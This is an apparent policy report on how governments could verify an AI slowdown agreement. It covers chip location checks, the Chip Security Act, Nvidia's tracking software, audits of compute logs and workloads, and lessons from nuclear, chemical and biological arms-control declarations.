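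An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer unless someone else can sign replies on its behalf or the server is wrong about its own position. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. For instance, Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao in China. If a server in Seoul gets a reply in less than 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Qingdao. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip might be in Qingdao or in Seoul on a slow connection.

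Slow replies from honest owners are common, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart. After some experiments with real servers, it expects that a strict test might fail to confirm the location of a correctly placed chip more than half the time. Inspectors could reduce these failures by allowing for normal network delays. But an owner with a private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer than it is by sending replies faster than the inspectors expect.

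The chip's signing time also counts as travel time. If signing takes half a millisecond, even a server in the same room can only show that the chip is within 75 kilometres, unless inspectors can measure the signing time separately.

Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Some recent methods have a median error below 10 kilometres where there are many well-placed servers, but IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres for delay checks in general. That is often enough to identify the country, though not always near a border. A 150-kilometre circle around Gdansk in Poland includes Kaliningrad in Russia.

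Identifying the country a chip is in is useful for export controls, where the main question is whether the chip has reached China, but much less useful for checking a declaration that gives the location of each building. An owner could move 5,000 chips from a licensed site to a covert one 30 kilometres away and still pass a country-level check. The United States and China would mostly have chips on their own territory, so remote checks could supplement cameras and inventories but could hardly replace them.

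### Servers, keys and older chips

The servers have to be close to the chips, because a reply from 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 6.7 milliseconds and leaves a very large area in which the chip could be. Servers for Chinese data centres would therefore have to be in China. If the Chinese authorities secretly moved one next to a covert site, it would measure a real delay but link it to the wrong location. The United States would want cameras or seals on the servers to prevent this, and China would want the same for any in America.

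Scher and Thiergart regard the chip's private key as the main security problem. An owner who extracts the key can copy it to a cheap device at the declared site, which then responds in place of a chip that is somewhere else. If every chip has a different key, the owner has to repeat this for each chip it wants to hide. That may be too much trouble for a smuggler, but a state could spend years looking for a flaw that lets it extract the key from any chip of the same model. IAPS considers treaty verification one of the hardest cases because the violator may have large resources and not mind being caught.

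Owners can also disconnect a chip. Inspectors can tell that it has stopped replying, but not whether it is in a covert project, in storage or broken. IAPS suggests using missing replies to choose where to investigate, and keeping a central register of the chips that should reply. A stricter design would disable any chip that failed to confirm its location. This would make covert use harder, but owners would have to accept that someone else could switch off their hardware.

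Nvidia's signed integrity check works on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100. Scher and Thiergart mention adding a second processor beside existing chips, but inspectors would need to visit each site to install it and check that nobody had moved it to a different server. For millions of older chips, counts and cameras are more practical.

### The Chip Security Act

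U.S. law may soon require some form of location check. The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled chips. A later draft published by the House Rules Committee also accepted regular on-site audits and inventories, which would help with older hardware. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Another version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with a government study of possible mechanisms.

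By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to keep it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

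The act would create records that inspectors could use to look for missing exports. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States or that Huawei makes in China, though a slowdown agreement would have to count those too.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and perhaps impossible, but Nvidia has since built a version of it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large numbers of chips, now called Fleet Intelligence. According to TechInformed, the customer installs a program that estimates location from how long it takes to reach Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* explains that the result indicates the country where the chips are operating.

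On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were Blackwells, 100,000 chips would be only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

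Nvidia's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence describes how chips sign the integrity check, but not how the software measures location. The customer controls the server that runs the program, so if the program answers the timing messages without a signature from the chip, a dishonest customer might be able to answer them from another machine. The software may still catch careless smugglers, but a government would need to examine the location check before relying on it against another state.

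### China's reaction

Chinese regulators have treated location tracking as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips for the Chinese market. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the agency said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. CGTN also mentioned the Senate's proposal for location checks. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips contain any means of remote access or control.

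Beijing also objected when senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. An embassy spokesman accused Washington of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He was responding to all three bills, so his statement doesn't show what China would think of location checks that applied equally to both countries.

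China would probably find a check that only reports location easier to accept than one that can also disable the chip. But China would still have to trust keys that an American company installed. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips, since Huawei could keep copies of the keys and use them to sign location reports for chips that had moved. The two governments might have to supervise the installation of keys at each other's factories, or attach a jointly designed device to each server.

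## Auditing how declared chips are used

A correct chip count shows how much training a company could do, but not how much it did. Suppose inspectors confirm that a company has 100,000 H100s at its declared site. In 30 days, those chips could perform about 10^26 training operations at 40% of their peak speed, or none if the company used them only to serve customers, and an inspector couldn't tell which had happened by looking at the racks.

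To find out what the chips did, an auditor needs the company's log of its workloads and some reason to believe it.

### Reconciling the hours

The auditor first compares the chip-hours in the log with the total available. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. If the log covers 65 million, the company has to explain the other 7 million, or 9.7% of the total. H100s could perform about 10^25 training operations in those 7 million chip-hours.

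Some of the gap is probably innocent. The imaginary company in the example disclosure by Dean and Larsen leaves 7% of its compute idle, which would be about 5 million of the 72 million chip-hours. The auditor should still ask for evidence of each cause instead of accepting a single figure for idle time. The company might account for the month like this:

| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 72.00 |
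| Logged workloads | 65.00 |
| 2,000 spare chips, idle all month | 1.44 |
| 5,000 new chips, not yet in use for 15 days | 1.80 |
| Failures and restarts | 2.40 |
| Unexplained | 1.36 |

Installation records can show when the new chips started running, and repair orders and crash reports can support the figure for failures. The unexplained remainder equals about 1,900 chips running all month, which could perform 2 × 10^24 operations. An auditor enforcing a 10^26 ceiling could tolerate a gap of that size every month for a year. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, one month's gap would be enough for a banned run.

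A log can also add up and be false. If the company records 10 million chip-hours of training as customer work, the total is still 65 million. The auditor therefore needs measurements that don't come from the company's own software.

### Power and network measurements

Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones. Suppose a busy chip draws 600 watts on average and an idle one 100. The chips would then have used 39,700 megawatt-hours that month if the 7 million missing chip-hours were idle, and 43,200 if they were busy. A meter can easily measure that 9% difference, but the auditor also needs to know how much power a busy chip draws. A 5% error in that figure changes the estimate by about 2,000 megawatt-hours. The 1.36 million unexplained chip-hours would add only 680 megawatt-hours if they were busy rather than idle.

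A meter for the whole building could show that most of the missing hours weren't idle, but not whether the last 1.36 million were idle. Meters on each rack would be much more useful, because the auditor could check whether the racks the company listed as idle were drawing power.

Measurements can also help check the type of work. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, and their network traffic is heavier than that of chips serving customers. If a cluster is logged as serving customers but its network traffic looks like training, the auditor has reason to ask questions.

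The distinction between training and inference has become less reliable, however. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers train it on the results, so inference makes up much of the work. Very large models also need several chips to answer one customer, and those chips exchange a lot of data. Measurements can expose a false log entry, but they seldom show what the chips were doing.

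### Re-running a sample

The auditor can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the work. While the chips run, the company records each workload's inputs and outputs and gives the auditor a hash of each record. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but any change to the file would change the hash, so the company can't rewrite a record undetected after handing over its hash. The auditor later picks records at random, asks the company for the originals and runs the same code on the same data. If the results match, the company did the work it recorded.

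An auditor can check a training run by repeating a small part of it. Developers save a model's weights at regular intervals, so the auditor can start from one saved copy, run the recorded code and compare the result with the next copy. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 such segments and 5% of them are false. If the auditor re-runs 59 segments chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is false. This takes about 0.6% of the compute used for the original run.

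Two honest runs of the same workload may differ slightly, because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow. A larger allowance lets more false records pass, while a smaller one casts suspicion on more honest owners. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it screened 5 million and wrongly flagged one in a million, inspectors would have five false alarms to investigate every day.

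Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch could mean cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Inspectors who dismiss mismatches as faults lose much of their power to deter cheating, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat each one as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system beforehand for typical false alarms and agree on stages of investigation. A commenter on Cankaya's draft doubted that a procedure could solve the problem, because the detector's rate of false alarms limits how confidently anyone can assign blame.

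The auditor can re-run only work that the company recorded. A larger sample makes the auditor more likely to find false records, but it doesn't help with the 1.36 million chip-hours that have no record.

### Deciding what the work was for

Even a perfect re-run doesn't show whether the company put the work in the right category. An experiment may run exactly as the log describes and still be capabilities research labelled as safety research. To judge this, the auditor has to read the code, look at the data and ask what the researchers hoped to learn.

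AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find this very difficult, because companies know more about their research than regulators do and most research probably contributes to both safety and capabilities. It would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee, so that they could read internal messages and talk to the staff who ran an experiment. The auditors would still need enough expertise to disagree with those staff.

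The auditor can estimate the error by having independent reviewers reclassify a sample. Suppose a company reports that 20% of its compute went to capabilities research. The auditor draws 400 pieces of work from the other 80%, in proportion to the compute they used, and the reviewers decide that 20 of them were capabilities research. This suggests that 5% of that compute was mislabelled, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. Since 5% of 80% is 4%, the real share was about 24%. If the reviewers recognise only half of the mislabelled work, the real share was about 28%, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal the work they missed.

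Work is harder to classify when a customer's contract forbids the company from keeping transcripts, because the auditor has to rely on details such as the customer's identity, the model and the number of tokens. A company might also benefit from research on chips that belong to someone else. AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. Auditors could check purchases and training datasets for breaches. Lifland adds that a company could use a competitor's public models for its research, and that use wouldn't appear in its own chip-hours.

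### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic scheme of logs, classification and audits is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They consider seven kinds of attack, five of which affect the chips or the logging system. The other two are using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work. They worry most about these two, partly because a company can drift into them without anyone deciding to lie. They want each company to state explicitly that it does neither.

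The 6% estimate comes from an argument that no outside group appears to have tested. It assumes that companies adopt the additional measures. The underlying scheme also assumes that the log covers all of a company's compute, and that work outside the capabilities category can't produce large gains in capabilities. The estimate would be too low if auditors had missed a data centre, or if AI systems learned to do useful research with very little compute.

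How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule and on what the percentage refers to. If it means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reports cutting capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its compute might have cut it only to 26%. That is 30% more than it reported, but still a reduction of about three-fifths. If the error is 6% of the reported share, the true figure is only about 21%. Either error would probably be small enough for a cap on research.

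An average error of 6% would be too large for enforcing a ceiling on training runs. If a company has a million H100s, 6% of its compute is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. An auditor enforcing a ceiling would have to look for individual large runs.

Dean and Larsen expect the duty to publish to improve the figures because executives and board members who might be punished for false statements would probably check their own company's records more carefully. But the executives might lie, or a group inside the company might deceive them. A company could test the 6% figure by having a separate team mislabel known amounts of work and seeing how much of it the auditors found. The test would be more convincing if the company rewarded the team for hiding work from the auditors.

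### Auditing a rival's data centres

An American regulator could send auditors into an American company and require them to keep its secrets. Giving Chinese auditors the same access would expose the company's weights, code and customer data to a rival state. Cankaya's design is meant for this second case, and assumes that the owner and the inspector are hostile governments working with their companies, with the owner trying to cheat and the inspector trying to steal.

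Inspectors would attach network taps to the cables between servers. A tap copies the data passing along a cable, hashes it and sends the inspectors only the signed hash. The owner receives a copy of everything the tap sends and can recalculate the hashes to check that the tap isn't leaking secrets. Cankaya wants the taps to be simple devices that run no software. Neither side would trust a digital chip made by the other, so several devices from different suppliers would calculate each hash and compare the results.

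Inspectors could add analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power, sound or radio waves. Power sensors can help check whether chips were busy without reading the data being processed. Cankaya would instead use sensors to detect radio or acoustic signals that might carry data out of a building cut off from outside networks. These sensors would send inspectors only an alarm.

The two sides need a jointly trusted data centre to test a sample of the hashed records. This is a small secure facility where both accept the result of a re-run. It would be inside the monitored site and have no outside connection, so confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Each side could bring its own computers, give them the same records and require the results to match. Only an answer in an agreed format would leave the room, such as whether the records matched the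 declared model. The computers' memory would then have to be wiped.

The protection comes mainly from how little information the checks release. If each check produces a single yes or no, 10,000 checks release 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters are about 2 terabytes, so inspectors couldn't copy the model from those answers. But a badly chosen question could reveal a valuable fact about how the model works, so the parties would have to negotiate the questions as well as the equipment.

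Two techniques could avoid the need for a separate facility. One is confidential computing, in which some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell, encrypt data so that the computer's operator can't read it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) considers two ways to make this verifiable. Cankaya wouldn't rely on it alone between rival states, since neither is likely to trust a chip vendor to resist its own government. He would prefer the other technique, zero-knowledge proofs, if they become practical. These prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so inspectors wouldn't have to see the records or trust the computer that processed them.

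Cankaya also doubts that inspectors can enforce an agreement by checking only a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference. He wants enough evidence to identify every forward pass (a single run of data through a model). Inspectors could then look for approved models being used in forbidden ways, which he considers the hardest violation to detect. A simple training ceiling seems to require less evidence than this, and he asks readers of the draft whether he is attempting too much.

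Better taps wouldn't fix all of the design's weaknesses. Someone has to guard the equipment for as long as the agreement lasts, because Cankaya doesn't expect seals and other tamper-proofing to stop a capable state in the near future. If training runs across several data centres, inspectors would also have to account for data that legitimately leaves each site. One reader suspected that the design would require a ban on such training.

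### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers are building parts of this system, but on a very small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its own work. It is developing a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot uses a method called DiFR, which compares a model's recorded output with a recalculated version while allowing for small numerical differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that a computer's memory has been wiped.

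Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Its results should be better evidence than a demonstration by the builders alone. But a team at a research cluster can't reproduce everything a state might try over several years.

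Moving from one rack to a working site would be a large step. If a rack holds 32 chips, a site with 100,000 chips has more than 3,000 racks, and the taps would have to work on all of them without slowing the network much. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. His design goals also include a system that engineers can build from existing parts and install in weeks or months. Amodo gives no completion date for either project.

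Few people work on the problem. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on it. Interest is growing among researchers, and more than 100 attended a May meeting on how outsiders can check AI systems without unrestricted access to them (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and starting research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation, two American research funders. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* concedes that governments currently favour faster AI development and that verification alone probably wouldn't change their minds. It argues for doing the research anyway, because leaders who later decided to slow down might have little time to develop the tools.

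### What would have to stop in the meantime

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks that if the United States and China agreed to pause training before workload verification tools were ready, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. That might stop far more than training. He says he isn't an expert, but his reasoning is sound. A power meter can confirm a shutdown, but it can't distinguish permitted from forbidden work once the chips are running.

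A government acting alone could leave more chips running. AI Futures Project believes the United States could require its own companies to slow down with almost no preparation, because auditors inside a company can read its records. For a temporary pause, it suggests letting companies use chips only for outside customers and requiring them to leave the rest idle. The company in Dean and Larsen's example uses 68% of its compute for research. If it had 100,000 chips, it would have to find customers for 68,000 or switch them off. It could still prepare data before the pause, and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

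Two rival states might compromise by limiting the connections between chips, since clusters with slow links can still serve customers. Scher and Thiergart list such limits among the methods they consider underexplored or particularly promising. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But the limits wouldn't stop a company from using inference for AI research, so they would suit a pause on training better than a cap on research.

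Data centres could restart one at a time as engineers fitted and tested the taps. If a team equipped 50 racks a day, a site with 3,000 racks would take two months.

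## How declarations and intelligence worked in arms control

No government has yet had to judge another's count of AI chips, but governments have judged declarations about weapons for decades. In some cases, later events revealed what a declaration had left out, so we can compare what inspectors learned from the declared figures with what they learned from intelligence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses the nuclear part of this history to examine whether states could verify an AI treaty. Baker later led the RAND study of AI agreements.

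### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. It also had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material, but it delayed the necessary agreement until April 1992, nearly five years past the deadline. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes the declaration that followed on 4 May. It listed a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, neither of which the IAEA had officially known about. North Korean officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it was all they had ever separated, in a single operation in 1990.

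The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. If the officials were telling the truth, both came from the same fuel, so their compositions should have matched each other and the declared history of the reactor. In July 1992 the inspectors began to find mismatches, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Fischer adds that the analyses pointed to several separation operations, so North Korea had presumably made more plutonium than it declared. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms, which mattered because the IAEA assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms.

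The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that North Korea had left off its list. Both looked like nuclear waste stores, and someone had planted trees to disguise them. Samples from the waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had actually separated. In September 1992 IAEA officials briefly visited one of the sites and saw a one-storey building under military control. They later learned it had another level underground.

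North Korea refused to let inspectors return and take samples. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, which gives inspectors access to places or information beyond their normal rights. North Korea refused that too, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, which only invited it to comply.

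IAEA inspectors found a contradiction in North Korea's declaration in only about two months, but nobody outside the country has established how much plutonium was missing. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in such disorder that inspectors could no longer use it to reconstruct the reactor's history. In October the United States promised to arrange two power reactors, worth about $4 billion, in return for a freeze on the programme. Under the deal, the IAEA would have to wait at least five years to inspect the suspected waste stores. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

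North Korea's declaration was useful to the inspectors even though it was false, because a laboratory could test its specific claims about one batch of plutonium and one load of fuel. The satellite images on their own showed only two buildings that North Korea said were military.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It created no inspectorate and originally required no declaration of laboratories. The Soviet Union joined at the start and assured the other members that it complied, while an organisation called Biopreparat was developing weapons at research institutes that officially did civilian work. From 1987, members exchanged information each year about their high-security laboratories, but the Soviet Union did not mention a weapons programme in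 its reports.

American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons but had little proof. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Without access to the laboratory, outsiders couldn't establish the cause.

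The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The convention had been in force for 14 years. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied having worked on weapons. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia filed a declaration that the programme had continued until March of that year. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States later in 1992 and described it in more detail. Russia also agreed to let American and British experts visit military sites, but never opened its main military biological laboratories.

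The case also suggests that insiders in a police state may rarely talk. If 10,000 people understood what they were working on, they accumulated 140,000 person-years of secret work before Pasechnik defected. One known senior informant in that time works out to about 0.0007% per person per year, roughly 1/700 of the 0.5% in the earlier example of a secret AI project. The real rate may be higher, because others may have talked to foreign agencies without it becoming public. But if a treaty relied only on Chinese or American insiders to reveal violations, it could be a long time before one came forward.

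### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa signed its inspection agreement with the IAEA in September 1991 and declared its nuclear material and facilities. It did not mention that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT. The treaty required it to account for the nuclear material it held at the time, but not to disclose past weapons work. Other governments suspected that the declaration might be incomplete, and IAEA members asked the agency to check.

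The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team tried to reconstruct what the country's enrichment plants had produced. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small part rich in uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, and a much larger depleted part. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amounts should balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched part + uranium-235 in the depleted part

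If South Africa had hidden some enriched uranium, the right-hand side would come out too small. The team found a discrepancy, but it may have come from poor measurement. The plant's managers had thought depleted uranium was worth little and had never set up a proper programme to measure it. Because there is so much of it, a small percentage error in measuring it can hide a large amount of bomb material. For example, 300 tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.4% uranium-235 would contain 1,200 kilograms of uranium-235. A 5% error in that figure is 60 kilograms, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb.

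The team therefore also checked the declared output against operating records and the plant's electricity use, and both matched. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s. The rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years, so it could have legally destroyed much of the evidence that supported its declaration.

South Africa also let the team visit every place it asked to see. At Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, the team saw a metal building with a concrete floor and found no evidence of nuclear testing. At the Pelindaba nuclear site, officials described Building 5000 as an abandoned facility for reactor experiments. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

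South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed the country's nuclear weapons programme on 24 March 1993, according to Stumpf (1995), the head of its Atomic Energy Corporation. The building at Vastrap stood over shafts drilled for nuclear tests, and scientists had used Building 5000 for weapons experiments. IAEA inspectors had visited both before the disclosure but could not confirm these uses. They had probably guessed that a weapons programme existed, since the declared stock included a large amount of weapon-grade uranium metal. After the disclosure, the IAEA also examined the programme's records and found no sign that South Africa had kept uranium back.

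South Africa's declaration therefore appears to have covered everything it was required to. The rest came out 18 months later, because the government chose to disclose it. To avoid the same gap, a slowdown agreement that limits all the compute used over a model's history would have to ask about past training runs and require companies to keep the records.

### Syria's twenty amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria joined under Russian and American pressure to avoid airstrikes. It declared its chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Foreign governments helped remove the declared chemicals from Syria in 2014 and later destroyed all of them.

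But President Bashar al-Assad's government kept changing the declaration. It made 20 amendments, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025), and inspectors still couldn't confirm the final version. They raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by early 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical weapons material that Syria might not have declared, according to the OPCW (2026). These problems go beyond the one or two corrections that an honest government might have to make to a first declaration, especially during a civil war.

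Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. OPCW members eventually gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and suspended its voting rights when it failed to comply, as Al-Bab (2025) recounts. That was still the situation when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

Syria's new government opened the country to inspectors, who reported in May 2026 that they had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta. By then Syria had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Its ambassador to the OPCW still doubted that anyone could produce a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israel had bombed known weapons sites after Assad's fall.

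Finding these weapons took more than 12 years, although inspectors had known since 2014 that the figures were inconsistent. Chip inspectors could face the same problem if sales records showed that chips were missing but no intelligence located them.

### Iraq's false and disbelieved declarations

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear sites Iraq had declared. Iraq was also running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those sites. After the war the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In April 1991 Iraq admitted having chemical weapons and some missiles, but it denied having biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme.

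Iraq's lie about its nuclear programme lasted a few months. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying away calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq soon admitted to enriching uranium, and in September inspectors seized documents on bomb design.

Iraq lied about its biological weapons programme for four years. Inspectors learned from suppliers that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq couldn't explain where much of it had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also put these agents into bombs and missile warheads. The inspectors had compared Iraq's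 imports with the uses it could account for, just as an auditor could compare a country's chip imports with the chips it declares.

Iraq said it had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it had done so without inspectors present and had few records to prove it. In December 2002 it submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, stating that it had no banned weapons left. The United States and Britain rejected that claim. Part of the American case came from an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed to know of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and later admitted inventing them.

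Inspectors made more than 700 visits between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no active weapons programme, but the United States and its allies still invaded. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles in the early 1990s. The main claim in Iraq's 2002 declaration had been true, but after so many false declarations Iraq had no way to make other governments believe it.

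### How much an alarm proves

The mistake about Iraq was partly one of probability. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a country is cheating. They have a source of intelligence that raises an alarm about 60% of countries that cheat and 5% of countries that don't. Among 1,000 such countries, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 60 | 40 | 100 |
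| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 105 alarms are correct, so the probability of cheating after an alarm is about 57%. That justifies an inspection but is weak grounds for ending a treaty. If a second, independent source with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 94%. If the second report comes from the same informant by another route, the probability should stay at about 57%.

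Careless but honest record-keeping makes alarms less informative. If it raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, only 25% of alarms would be caused by cheating. False alarms also accumulate over the years, as well as across sources. At a rate of 5% a year for each country, two honest countries have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within ten years. An agreement needs a routine way to resolve false alarms, or it could collapse even if nobody cheated.

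The starting probability matters just as much. Because Iraq had lied so often, an official in 2002 might reasonably have put the chance that it was cheating at 80%. An alarm from the same source would raise this to 98%, while a check that found nothing would lower it only to 63%. Four independent checks that found nothing would lower it from 80% to 11%, but not for officials who treat each failure to find weapons as proof of clever hiding.

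### How the work divides

A declaration makes lying harder because it requires details. Baker notes that if Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, outsiders would need to know about many of its bases to prove the total false. If it reported the number at each base, inspecting one base could expose a lie. For the same reason, a national total of AI chips is much less useful than a count for each building.

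Details can also contradict each other. When the IAEA investigated a suspected secret reactor in Syria that Israel had bombed in 2007, it asked about large purchases of the mineral barite. Syria said hospitals needed it to shield radiation rooms, but according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

Most importantly, once a state has signed a complete list, any site missing from it is a breach, whatever the state says the site is for. The Soviet Union never provided such a list of its biological laboratories, so its accusers had to prove what scientists were doing inside them, and Biopreparat could answer that its institutes made medicines and vaccines.

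But a declaration can't lead inspectors to a site it omits. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA had special powers after the war. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's normal checks were the main reason for an investigation. The sample is small, and almost all of this happened before the countries had accepted stronger checks. The cases still suggest that an AI inspectorate without access to national intelligence would find few hidden data centres.

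Intelligence has weaknesses that declarations don't. An informant can invent a story, as Curveball did, and outsiders often can't check secret evidence. Governments also choose what to share, and Baker describes their sharing of intelligence with nuclear inspectors as voluntary, informal and inconsistent. An agency might stay silent about an ally's hidden site, or report a rival's suspicious building because it wants inspectors to see inside.

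### The Additional Protocol

The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme exposed a basic weakness in inspections. The agreements that NPT members signed from the early 1970s were designed to check declared material at declared sites. According to the explanations Baker collected, negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants. They also thought that most states couldn't build the necessary plants alone, and that broad rights of access were politically unacceptable.

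Checks on declared material worked well. Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these agreements. But while the agreements applied to them, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities in places that inspectors didn't visit.

The IAEA had a right to special inspections, but it treated them as an extreme measure, and North Korea showed how easily a state could refuse one. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, traces the reform that followed to the experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. That reform produced the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements.

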